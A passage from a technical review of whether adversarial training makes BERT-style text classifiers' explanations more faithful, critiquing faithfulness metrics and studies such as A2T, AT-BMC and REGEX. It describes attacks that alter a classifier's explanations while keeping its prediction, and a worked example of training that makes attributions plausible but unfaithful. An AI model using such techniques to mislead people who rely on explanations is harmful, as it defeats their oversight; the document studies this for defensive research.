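| A2T | 10.74 / 0.43 | 34.25 / 0.45 | 13.18 / −1.01 |
| A2T with BERT's substitutes | 9.12 / 0.09 | 32.17 / −0.12 | 11.14 / −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 / 0.26 | 32.21 / 0.05 | 10.94 / −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 / −0.04 | 0.39 / 0.05 | 11.10 / −1.06 |

A2T scored higher than ordinary training in all six comparisons, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can make models more interpretable. Only the gain for BERT on IMDB, 2.96 points, is sizeable. The other five are between 0.08 and 0.82 points. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but don't report how much these scores varied between runs.

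The gain also depends on where the substitutes come from. When they came from BERT, the score was lower than with ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. Yoo and Qi suspect that a model that fills in blanks often produces words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. Training with BERT's substitutes also reduced accuracy on unaltered text.

Some other figures cast doubt on the measure itself. After back-translation, BERT's score on Rotten Tomatoes was 0.39 instead of 33.43, although its accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training. RoBERTa's scores are all close to zero or negative. The Rotten Tomatoes snippets average about 20 words, so deleting ten removes half of a typical text, yet RoBERTa's average confidence barely changed. RoBERTa classified 87.5% of the snippets correctly, so it must have used some of their words. Either LIME failed to find those words,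 or RoBERTa's confidence stayed high without them. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT".

### Counting the words until the label changes

Crothers and colleagues used a simpler score, which they call fidelity. They replace a text's words with an unknown-word symbol, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted label changes. If this takes C of the text's n words, the text scores 1 − C/n. If the label never changes, the text scores zero. The model's fidelity is the average score over all texts.

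In the example, masking "superb" alone makes the classifier label the review negative. That is one word out of five, so the score is 0.8. For comparison, a second classifier gives the review the same total but spreads its weight more evenly.

| Classifier | superb, acting, slow | Probability of "positive" with 0, 1 and 2 words masked | AOPC (K = 2) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.82, 0.38, 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
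| Spread | 1.2, 0.9, −0.6 | 0.82, 0.57, 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Both explanations rank the words by their true weights, so both are exactly right. The classifier with spread-out weights gets lower faithfulness scores only because it can still answer correctly without its highest-weighted word.

AOPC also depends on the classifier's confidence. Doubling all the concentrated classifier's weights raises its AOPC from 0.33 to 0.51, even though its labels and the ranking of its words don't change and its fidelity stays at 0.8. If A2T made BERT more confident, BERT's AOPC could have risen without any improvement in LIME's explanations.

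Crothers and colleagues give the example of the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rates as positive with 99.1% probability. Integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking these three words lowers the probability to 71.7%, but masking more words raises it again, to 94.8% when only "words" is left. The explanation scores zero because the label never changes, even though its top-ranked words were the ones whose removal lowered the probability most.

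### Results for 32 adversarially trained classifiers

Crothers and colleagues took the classifiers and altered texts from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a public collection built to help people identify which attack produced a text. They used four of its datasets: SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on each dataset against each of four attacks (TextFooler, the genetic attack, HotFlip and DeepWordBug, which misspells words), for a total of 32 models. Each training set was half original texts and half adversarial examples. They ranked words using integrated gradients, with a sample of 200 texts for each dataset and model.

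The table gives fidelity on unaltered texts, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Before | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| BERT, climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 72.2 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
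| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

In the study by Crothers and colleagues, fidelity scores rose with adversarial training for 23 of the 32 models. On the two toxicity datasets, all 16 scores rose, by an average of 44 points. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, seven rose and nine fell, none by more than 3.7 points. Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity and that the differences follow no easily discernible pattern. The first conclusion is fair if it means that adversarial training doesn't reliably raise fidelity from one dataset to the next. But the scores clearly rose on the toxicity datasets, so the differences do follow a pattern.

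### What changed in the toxicity classifiers

Before adversarial training, three of the four toxicity classifiers scored low mainly because their labels rarely changed. The fourth, BERT on Wikipedia, usually changed its label, but only late in the masking. RoBERTa never changed its label during masking on 94% of the Civil Comments texts. Its average score of 5.0% therefore comes from the other 6%, which must have averaged about 83%. For these texts, masking roughly a sixth of the words was enough to change the label, so there's little sign that integrated gradients was selecting the wrong words.

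Removing words should rarely have changed the labels of the remaining texts. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are non-toxic, and Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic. A good classifier should therefore still label the comment non-toxic, but the fidelity score counts this as a failure of the explanation.

Adversarial training may have weakened this sensible behaviour by changing the mix of classes. In the toxicity datasets, Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, because they expected attackers to try to evade a filter. The adversarial half of the training data was therefore entirely toxic. If the original half of the Wikipedia data kept its usual proportions, the share of toxic comments in training rose from 9% to about 55%. Training on this mix favours predicting "toxic" when a comment is unclear.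 The training data also included many strange texts, such as comments full of misspellings, and almost all of them were labelled toxic. A comment with several unknown-word symbols looks strange too, so the classifier may be more likely to label it toxic.

The sentiment datasets fit this account, because the attacks on them covered every class and fidelity hardly changed. The best evidence comes from RoBERTa on Civil Comments after training against HotFlip. Its fidelity was 86.9% on unaltered comments, so masking about 13% of the words was typically enough to change the label. On adversarial examples, which all came from toxic comments, its fidelity was 1.0%, so masking almost never changed the label. A model that labels nearly any masked text toxic would produce both results, and even a random ranking of the words would then score well on inoffensive comments.

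The changed mix doesn't explain everything. After training against TextFooler, BERT scored 47.6% on unaltered Civil Comments texts and 80.7% on adversarial ones, so it can't have had a fixed bias toward "toxic". Crothers and colleagues don't report toxic and non-toxic texts separately or say in which direction the labels changed. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of additional toxic comments, all unaltered. If its fidelity rose as much, the additional comments would be enough to explain the increase without the attacks.

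Mislabelled training texts are another problem, especially for the sentiment datasets. When Asthana and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of the altered texts, the raters gave the original label to about 81% of the toxicity examples but only 50.7% of those from SST-2 and 48.3% of the climate tweets. One attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". These figures may overstate the mislabelling because they count a neutral rating as a changed label, but many of Crothers and colleagues' sentiment models probably still learned from examples with wrong labels. Yoo and Qi restricted A2T's edits more tightly, and their score also tended to fall when they switched to substitutes that were more likely to change the meaning. The two studies used different explainers and scores, but the quality of the adversarial examples may also explain part of their disagreement.

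### Masked texts and robust models

Crothers and colleagues' deeper objection is that masking produces texts unlike the training data. To show this, they averaged the outputs of the model's second-last layer over the words in each text, which gave one vector per text. As they masked more words, the average vector moved away from that of the unmasked dataset. On SST-2, where texts averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words), masking two moved the vectors far outside the region of the original texts. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so each mask had less effect, but they had to mask an average of 70% of the tokens before BERT's label changed.

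A model can behave in almost any way on such inputs without affecting its accuracy on real texts. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa had nearly the same F1 (90.3% and 90.7%), but BERT kept its label throughout the masking on only 9% of the comments, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's vectors also changed less on average, which the researchers suggest might explain the difference. Their evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause the label changes is indirect, because a vector can change a lot without making the output arbitrary.

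Masking can also work like an adversarial attack. In one AG News article about a recall vote in Venezuela, an attack changed BERT's label from world news to business by replacing "vote" with "election", and masking "vote" had the same effect. A reader would still recognise the article as world news in both cases, so the label change is a fault in the model. The fidelity score still counts the change caused by masking as evidence of a good explanation. A classifier that also relied on the rest of the article would be more robust but get a lower fidelity score.

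The same effect is larger for texts that have already fooled a model. For the ordinary BERT on SST-2, fidelity was 49.1% on unaltered reviews and 87.9% on successful TextFooler examples. A fooled model often depends on one or two substituted words, and masking them restores its original answer. Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking".

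If adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to losing a word, its faithfulness scores can fall even though the explanations are no less accurate. A2T's higher AOPC is ambiguous for the same reason. LIME may have ranked the words better, or BERT may have come to depend more on the ten words LIME ranked highest. A2T replaces words but never deletes them, so it did not directly train BERT to handle missing words.

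### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Explanations can change even when researchers simply repeat ordinary training. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers above the pre-trained network. The two models in each pair made the same prediction on the vast majority of texts. For those texts, the researchers listed the top quarter of the words in each model's explanation, then divided the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one.

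With integrated gradients, the overlap for BERT on SST-2 was 0.53. In a 20-word sentence, the top quarter is five words, and two lists that share three of the five have an overlap of 0.43, while sharing four gives 0.67. So two nearly interchangeable models typically disagreed on one or two of the five most important words. Across four transformers and four datasets, the overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 and averaged 0.56. The average was only slightly lower, at 0.50, when a trained model was compared with one whose upper layers were still random. KernelSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, distinguished the two cases much better, averaging 0.65 for the nearly interchangeable models and 0.29 when one model's upper layers were random.

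Zafar and colleagues treat the low overlap as a failure of the explanation methods, arguing that models that behave identically should get identical explanations. That argument holds only if the models agree on every possible input, but these pairs agreed only on most of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues also mention redundancy as a possible cause of the low overlap. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", one model may rely mostly on "superb" and the other on "wonderful". Their explanations should then differ, and both could be faithful.

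In either case, a difference between one ordinary model and one adversarially trained model means little unless it is larger than the difference between two ordinary models. Zafar and colleagues also found that explanations can get a fairly good faithfulness score without a trained model. On SST-2, using a BERT with random upper layers, masking words in the order KernelSHAP ranked them changed the predicted label after about half as many words as masking them in random order.

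### What a fair comparison would need

Crothers and colleagues recommend not comparing models with masking scores at all. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, think that the comparison can work if one first corrects for what each model makes possible. For each text, they search for the word orders that give the model's lowest and highest AOPC, and then place the explanation between these limits:

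$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both the concentrated and the spread classifier would score 1, because removing the words in any other order wouldn't lower their confidence faster. Comparing an explanation with the best possible one would also fix the fidelity score, which Edin and colleagues suspect has a similar flaw. The spread classifier can't change its label until it loses at least two words, so no explanation can do better than identifying two words whose removal changes the label.

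The highest possible AOPC varies a lot between models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT. Normalising the scores often changed which models ranked as most faithful but rarely changed the order of the explanation methods within one model. On AG News, Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Yoo and Qi measured A2T's gains by comparing models, so their scores would need normalising too.

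Some differences remained after normalisation. With the best explanation method, a BERT trained on IMDB scored 0.75 on longer Yelp reviews, while a RoBERTa trained on the same data scored 0.44. Yoo and Qi's suspicion about RoBERTa may therefore be right for some models. Edin and colleagues suggest that many explanation methods assume words contribute independently, and that this RoBERTa fits that assumption poorly. Adversarial training could make explanations more faithful by bringing a model's use of words closer to a simple sum. A normalised score could detect this change, but a raw AOPC could not separate it from the effects of confidence and the number of words the model uses.

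Normalisation still relies on masked texts, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies. Yin and colleagues instead leave every word in place, shift only the embeddings of the top-ranked words, and measure how large a shift it takes to change the label. A better explanation should need a smaller shift. For BERT on SST-2, the average shift was 0.853 for randomly chosen words, 0.655 for words chosen by masking one at a time and 0.546 for words chosen by gradient length. Masking-based scores rank the last two methods in the opposite order, so relying on one test alone would be unwise.

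The raw size of the shift can't be used to compare an ordinary model with a robust one either, because adversarial training aims to increase the shift that a model can withstand. It would be fairer to divide the shift by the shift for random words. This ratio is 0.64 for gradient length in these results, and it could be computed separately for each model. The test by Manna and Sett also avoids broken texts, but it uses only successful attacks, so an ordinary and a robust model would be tested on different texts.

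For an LSTM or CNN, a fair experiment would train several copies of each model from different starting weights and explain the same unaltered texts, using only those that every copy classifies correctly. It would keep class proportions equal in every training set and report scores separately for each class. It would also include a control model trained on the same number of randomly chosen synonym replacements, since any gain that this model shares can't come from the adversary's search for the worst case.

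## Training that targets the explanation itself

An attacker can change the explanation of a classifier's prediction without changing the prediction, which could mislead anyone who uses explanations to decide whether to trust the model. Several training methods therefore add loss terms that act directly on the explanation, usually alongside some form of adversarial training. FLAT, for example, penalises differences in importance between a word and its substitute. Other methods train the model to mark the words a person would mark, or to match word scores computed in advance.

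### Attacks that leave the prediction unchanged

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents the TextExplanationFooler attack. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words of a text and replaces the top-ranked ones with synonyms, but it looks for edits that change the attributions and rejects any that change the predicted label. It measures the change in attributions with the formula Manna and Sett use, which converts a correlation into a distance d between 0 and 1. Here, the correlation is the Pearson correlation between the words' attribution scores before and after the edit, and d is 0.5 if the scores are uncorrelated.

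The attack blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by the resulting d. It then goes down the ranking much as TextFooler does, trying 15 neighbours of each word and keeping the one that gives the largest d. In the experiments it could replace up to 40% of a text's words. It needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its gradients.

In a classifier with max-pooling, a small edit can change the explanation completely while barely changing the score. Suppose the positive score is the larger of two numbers, 1.00 from "superb" and 0.95 from "acting". The plain gradient and integrated gradients both give all the credit to "superb". Replacing "superb" with "excellent", which scores 0.90, lowers the positive score only to 0.95, but both methods now give all the credit to "acting".

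Ivankay and colleagues tested a CNN, an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). Their five datasets were AG News, IMDB, short film reviews, Yelp reviews with one to five stars, and real and fake news articles. They explained predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and, where the model had an attention mechanism, attention weights. For every model, dataset and explanation method, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym replacement did.

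They report the average changes in graphs but give figures for two examples. In a news article about a possible American base in Romania, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The probability of the correct topic, world news, fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the integrated-gradients scores before and after the attack had a correlation of −0.07. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" gave a correlation of 0.18.

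No architecture was clearly more robust than the others when the researchers used plain or integrated gradients. Transformers' attention weights seemed to change less than other explanations did, although BERT's later layers were more fragile than its earlier ones.

The choice of substitute mattered more than the choice of word to replace. Picking words in random order weakened the attack slightly, while picking random synonyms made it little better than a fully random attack. Edits made for one model and explainer also worked on others. With about 10% of the words replaced, some of these transferred edits lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random edits did.

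The researchers compiled a fixed list of the most common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", "whopping" for "great" and "wicked" for "bad". An attacker can apply this list without running the model, and doing so also lowered the correlation.

Ivankay and colleagues conclude, by much the same reasoning as Yin and colleagues, that the explanations are unfaithful. Yet both explanations in the max-pooling example are correct. Many of the replacements also aren't synonyms, and a classifier may have good reason to treat "clinton" differently from "rumsfeld", or "whopping" differently from "great".

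Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, ran similar attacks on RoBERTa with integrated gradients, using 872 sentences from SST-2. The highest success rate, 86% of the sentences, came from misspelling the word with the highest attribution, but an explanation ought to change if the misspelling stops the model from using its main evidence. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded on 67.1% of the sentences, changing inflections on 39.5% and deleting the least important words on 32.1%.

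### Whether robust predictions protect explanations

Adversarial training limits how much the output changes when the input does, but a gradient explanation depends on the output's slope. A classifier can keep its output almost constant while its slope shifts from one word to another. In the max-pooling example, the edit reduces the score by only 0.05, so training on the edited review would give the model very little to correct. However, an adversary with a large enough step can exploit places where the slope rises sharply, so training against it should indirectly smooth some of them out.

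Ivankay et al. and Atmakuri et al. attacked only models without adversarial training. Chen and Ji compared explanations from adversarially trained models, but their attacks targeted predictions. None of these experiments shows how an attack on explanations affects a robust text classifier.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested directly how adversarial training affects a convolutional network's gradient explanations on images. Adversarial training reduced the explanations' sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no change and about 2 means a complete reversal. Ordinary training with a large learning rate reduced it more, to 0.10, but the researchers also found that such gains often don't carry over to attention weights. Expecting the same on text would be risky, because their attacks change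 pixels by tiny amounts, while replacing a word moves its embedding much further.

### Training a classifier and a rationale extractor together

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents AT-BMC, short for adversarial training with a boundary match constraint. AT-BMC learns from rationales marked by people to predict a label and mark the words that justify it, rather than leaving the explanation to a separate attribution method.

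Both tasks use the same BERT encoder. For n labelled texts, m of which have human rationales, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(e_j\mid y_j,x_j)$$

Here e records, for each word, whether a person marked it. A linear layer predicts the label y, and a conditional random field predicts e by scoring whole sequences of yes/no decisions rather than one word at a time. The extractor also receives the label, so it can select different words in positive and negative reviews.

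The extractor takes the label as input, but the classifier takes the entire text and never receives the rationale. The classifier could therefore label a review positive because of "plot" while the extractor correctly marks "superb acting". Sharing an encoder makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The training uses two kinds of perturbation. The first changes names, places and numbers in the text, or expands or contracts names. It can replace up to 20% of the words but leaves the rationale unchanged, so the label and the rationale should still be correct. Li and colleagues call these texts adversarial examples, but they don't describe searching for the edits that most worsen the model's predictions.

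The second kind shifts the embeddings using two steps of projected gradient descent. One loss term trains the model to classify the shifted text correctly, and another, as in virtual adversarial training, penalises any change in its output probabilities. The paper limits the total length of the shift to 0.00001. Even if the loss gradient had a length of 100, a shift of that size would raise the loss by only about 0.001. If the code follows the paper, the first term is therefore nearly the same as the ordinary classification loss, and any benefit might come from giving classification more weight relative to extraction.

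The boundary constraint deals with a weakness of the extractor, which can mark scattered fragments instead of whole phrases. Additional layers predict where each rationale starts and ends, and another gives each pair of a start i and an end j a probability o that they belong together:

$$L_{\mathrm{match}}=-\sum_{i,j}c_{i,j}\log o_{i,j}$$

The value c is 1 for a correct pair and 0 otherwise. If a person marked "superb acting" and the model gives the pair "superb" and "acting" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. As printed, the formula does not penalise wrong pairs, because they all have c = 0, so a model could minimise it by giving every pair a probability of 1. The code may use the usual two-sided version.

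### What adversarial training adds to the rationales

Li and colleagues tested AT-BMC on film reviews and on MultiRC, where the model reads a passage and judges whether an answer to a question is correct. People had marked rationales in only 1,200 of the roughly 26,000 training reviews. The table gives accuracy, then the F1 for agreement with the words people marked. Both are percentages averaged over three runs.

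| Model | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full AT-BMC | 94.0 / 50.6 | 67.7 / 57.3 |
| Without edited texts | 93.5 / 48.0 | 66.6 / 55.5 |
| Without embedding shifts | 93.6 / 48.1 | 63.6 / 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1 / 47.7 | 63.9 / 54.7 |
| Without the boundary constraint | 93.8 / 47.4 | 67.2 / 55.7 |
| Full AT-BMC with a larger encoder (RoBERTa-large) | 95.8 / 59.6 | 76.4 / 64.8 |

Removing both kinds of perturbation lowered agreement by 2.9 points on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC. The standard deviations across runs were about half a point, so the drop is probably real. It is small compared with the gains from a larger encoder, which were 9.0 and 7.5 points.

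The two kinds of perturbation also seem to have largely the same effect. On film reviews, removing only the edited texts lowered the agreement score by 2.6 points, removing only the embedding shifts lowered it by 2.5, and removing both lowered it by only 2.9. Li and colleagues call the two complementary, which fits the accuracy figures for film reviews but not the agreement scores.

The edited texts may help simply because they add training data. The 1,198 edited film reviews almost doubled the number of reviews with rationales. A control with the same number of additional human-marked reviews would show whether the edits themselves matter. Agreement stayed above 40 with only 5% of the rationales, so the model depends less on having many of them than one might expect.

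Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of plausibility. Li and colleagues examined errors in 50 film reviews and found that 24% of the errors came from incomplete human marking. For example, the model marked "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", while the person marked only the first. In another 48%, the model marked small fragments that overlapped with the human rationale, which is the problem the boundary constraint was meant to solve.

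### Attack results that don't add up

Li and colleagues also attacked 100 film reviews. Their comparison includes ordinary BERT and an earlier model by Pruthi and colleagues that learned to classify and extract rationales without AT-BMC's adversarial training. The table gives accuracy after each attack. TextBugger is another attack that alters words.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Pruthi and colleagues | AT-BMC |
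|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 9% | 22% |
| TextBugger | 9% | 31% | 38% |
| PWWS | 3% | 4% | 38% |

The paper emphasises the success rate of the attacks, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack flips. For PWWS, it fell from 96.67% with ordinary BERT to 26.92% with AT-BMC. However, AT-BMC still classified 38 of the 100 texts correctly after the attack, so a success rate of 26.92% means that it classified only 52 correctly before the attack. The figures for TextFooler and TextBugger also give 52. This is hard to reconcile with the reported test accuracy of 93.97%. If AT-BMC had started with 94 correct texts and ended with 38, the success rate of PWWS would have been about 60%.

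The discrepancy matters because a classifier that labelled every review positive would also get about half of them right, and no attack could change its answers. The cause could be harmless, such as an error in how the evaluation handled labels, but until someone finds it, these results are weak evidence of robustness.

It is also unclear which part of AT-BMC helped against attacks, because the ablations cover only unaltered texts. Pruthi and colleagues' model had most of AT-BMC's advantage over ordinary BERT against TextBugger, but almost none of it against PWWS. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the extracted rationales stayed the same under attack, and explicitly chose to test the robustness of the classification instead.

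Their conclusion that robust models lead to better rationales therefore depends mainly on the drop of two to three points in agreement when they removed adversarial training. This drop supports a modest gain in plausibility for BERT, but it doesn't show that the rationales describe the classifier's decisions any better.

### Matching attention to attributions

Three of the same researchers later aimed at faithfulness instead. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) combine robustness training with explanation guidance in a method called REGEX, which needs no human rationales. Its loss is

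$$L_{\mathrm{classify}}+0.01\,L_{\mathrm{gradient}}+0.5\,L_{\mathrm{virtual}}+0.01\,L_{\mathrm{guidance}}$$

The second term penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, along with the size of the model's parameters. The third is virtual adversarial training on the embeddings. The last term penalises the difference between the model's attention weights and its integrated-gradients scores, once for the full text and once for a copy with the lowest-scoring 15% of tokens masked. This trains the model to attend to the words that its own explanations rank highly. Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

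Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on six review datasets and scored explanations by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the top-ranked words alone preserve the model's output, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them lowers it. Both scores share the general flaws of masking tests, but the experiments also score randomly ranked words as a useful control. The table gives the change from the ordinary model to REGEX on SST and on Amazon reviews of musical instruments. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

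| Explanation | SST: sufficiency | SST: comprehensiveness | Instruments: sufficiency | Instruments: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.38 to 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.19 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.39 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.25 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.29 to 0.56 |

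On the instrument reviews, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose by 0.41, but random words also improved by 0.36. Most of that gain must therefore come from a change in how the model handles short fragments, not from better explanations. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell, and stayed just 0.03 above random. DeepLift did better, with its lead over random ranking growing from 0.05 to 0.30 in sufficiency and from 0.03 to 0.40 in comprehensiveness. On SST, all three methods improved relative to random ranking on both measures.

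REGEX appears to make some explanations more faithful on some datasets, and the benefit depends heavily on the explainer. These results don't support the abstract's claim of improvement in all settings, and the paper itself reports that comprehensiveness fell for some methods on some datasets.

### Which part of REGEX does the work

The ablations on SST separate the two halves of the method. Each of the last two columns gives sufficiency and then comprehensiveness.

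| Training | F1 on full texts | DeepLift | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.26 |
| Explanation guidance only | 90.6% | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Robustness training only | 85.2% | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| Both | 89.7% | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.43 |

Explanation guidance alone left sufficiency almost unchanged and lowered comprehensiveness. Robustness training alone produced most of the improvement, but it lowered F1 by about five points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs. Adding guidance to robustness training restored nearly all the lost F1 and further improved DeepLift explanations. For integrated gradients, the added guidance raised comprehensiveness slightly but lowered sufficiency.

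This is some of the more direct evidence that training for robustness can raise faithfulness scores on text, since most of the gain didn't come from the half of the loss aimed at explanations. But it comes from one transformer and one dataset, and further ablations make the pattern less clear. With guidance in place, removing either the gradient penalty or virtual adversarial training reduced DeepLift's sufficiency to about 0.31, while removing both left it at 0.42. Li and colleagues suggest that the two terms may interact, that the scores vary between runs, or that the masked inputs are too unfamiliar. Any of these would make a single ablation unreliable. It is also unclear how virtual adversarial training could have such a large effect, since the stated size of the embedding shift is again 0.00001.

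Another test relies less on the model's reaction to masked text. It repeats Zafar and colleagues' comparison of models that differ only in their random starting values. Li and colleagues trained four such models, scored words by attention times its gradient, and compared the top quarter of words in each explanation. The average overlap across the six pairs was 0.36 for ordinary training and 0.49 for REGEX. With RoBERTa-large, it rose from 0.40 to 0.54. REGEX therefore made explanations more reproducible, but two models trained with it still disagreed on many of the top words.

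The second test trains a new classifier on only the words an explanation selects, so short inputs are familiar to it. On SST, with DeepLift's top 20% of words, F1 was 84.4% for explanations of the ordinary model and 87.3% for explanations of REGEX. On IMDB, with only 2% of the words, the scores were nearly equal, at 87.2% and 87.6%. REGEX's explanations therefore sometimes select words that are more informative about the label, but the model being explained may not have used those words.

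### Attribution priors from a larger model

An attribution prior is a set of word scores, fixed before training, that says how much each word ought to matter. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes such scores partly from a large language model and trains RoBERTa to reproduce them. If a^p is the prior and a^s the vector of the classifier's own integrated-gradients scores, the loss is

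$$L_{\mathrm{classify}}+\beta\,\|a^{p}-a^{s}\|^2$$

The paper uses no adversarial training. Its tasks involve classifying what a user wants, and many of the classes are similar. LIME tends to highlight words that two similar classes share. For a request to check an alarm, it might highlight "alarm", which also appears in requests to set one, instead of "check", which distinguishes the two.

The proposed prior, CAP (class-aware attribution prior), puts the full list of classes in the prompt of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Like LIME, it masks random words and fits a linear model to the results, but the linear model predicts −1/log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This transformation magnifies differences between probabilities near 1. With natural logarithms, the value is about 1.4 for a probability of 0.5, 9.5 for 0.9 and 99.5 for 0.99. Words that take the language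 model from nearly certain to completely certain can therefore dominate the prior.

The table gives results, in per cent, for Banking77, a set of customers' requests to a bank, sorted into 77 classes. Sufficiency here is the share of its confidence that the model loses when given only its top-ranked words, so lower is better.

| Source of the prior | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered requests | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
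|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 70.3 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Integrated gradients from a first RoBERTa | 93.0 | 77.9 | 61.8 | 32.8 |
| LIME on Llama | 92.8 | 75.9 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| CAP | 93.4 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| All three combined | 93.5 | 85.0 | 68.2 | 24.0 |

The combined prior raised accuracy on altered requests by 14.7 points. RoBERTa's own integrated gradients, used as the prior, could provide over half of that gain. These gradients contain only what a first round of training had already produced, so part of the benefit seems to come from making attributions more regular, regardless of the language model's knowledge. With only five training examples per class, the combined prior's gain on altered Banking77 requests was smaller, from 53.82% to 58.05%.

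The robustness test also favours the method. The researchers used CAP's scores to find keywords and pairs of easily confused classes, then had the language model GPT-4o insert keywords from one class into requests from the other or swap them. A classifier trained to match CAP's word-importance scores has an advantage on a test built from those scores. Some swaps could also change the correct label, since replacing "set" with "check" in a request about an alarm changes what the user wants. An attack such as TextFooler, which chooses edits by their effect on the classifier being tested, would have been more independent.

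Image researchers have tried combining such guidance with adversarial training. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to identify features to suppress and also train the model on adversarial examples.

### Learning the score instead of the reason

When the loss includes an explanation, a model can improve the explanation without changing what it relies on. In the earlier example, "a very bad sign", let s be 1 if a review contains "sign" and 0 if it doesn't, and define b the same way for "bad". Suppose a poor classifier ignores "bad" and uses s as its score for negative sentiment. Integrated gradients correctly gives "sign" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0. An attribution prior that favours "bad" would penalise this explanation.

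Training could satisfy the prior by changing the score to

$$F=s+6\,s(1-s)\,b$$

The new term is zero whenever s is 0 or 1, which covers every real review. All the predictions therefore stay the same. But integrated gradients also evaluates the classifier at points between the blank input and the real one, such as s = b = 0.5, where the new term isn't zero. Adding up the gradients along that path gives

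$$\mathrm{IG}_{s}=\int_0^1\left[1+6\alpha(1-2\alpha)\right]d\alpha=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_{b}=\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=1$$

"Bad" now receives all the attribution, as the prior requires, and completeness still holds because the attributions add up to 1. But deleting "bad" from the review doesn't change the classifier's score, while deleting "sign" removes all of it, so the explanation has become more plausible but entirely unfaithful.

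Training may never find such a solution in practice, and changing the model's reasons may often be easier, but the attribution loss does not distinguish between the two. The same concern applies more simply to AT-BMC, whose extractor can improve while its classifier keeps using the same words. In REGEX, the loss pulls attention towards integrated gradients, so their agreement after training is little evidence that either is right.

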